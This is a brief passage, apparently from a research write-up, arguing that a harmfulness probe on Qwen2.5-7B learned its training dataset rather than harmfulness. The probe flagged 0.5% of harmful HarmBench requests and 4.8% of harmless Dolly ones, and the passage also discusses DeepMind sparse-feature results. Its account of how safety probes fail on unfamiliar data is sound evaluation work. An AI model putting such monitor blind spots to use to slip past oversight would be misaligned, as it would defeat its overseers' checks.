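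Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the probe having learned the dataset. One of their probes, on Qwen2.5-7B, separated a set of forbidden questions from Alpaca with 99.4% accuracy. On new data, it flagged 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests and 4.8% of the harmless Dolly ones. A badly placed cut-off could explain why it missed so many harmful requests, but not why it flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

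The DeepMind results are consistent with a small set of sparse features being enough on familiar sources, but they don't show whether the dictionary omits part of the signal on new ones.
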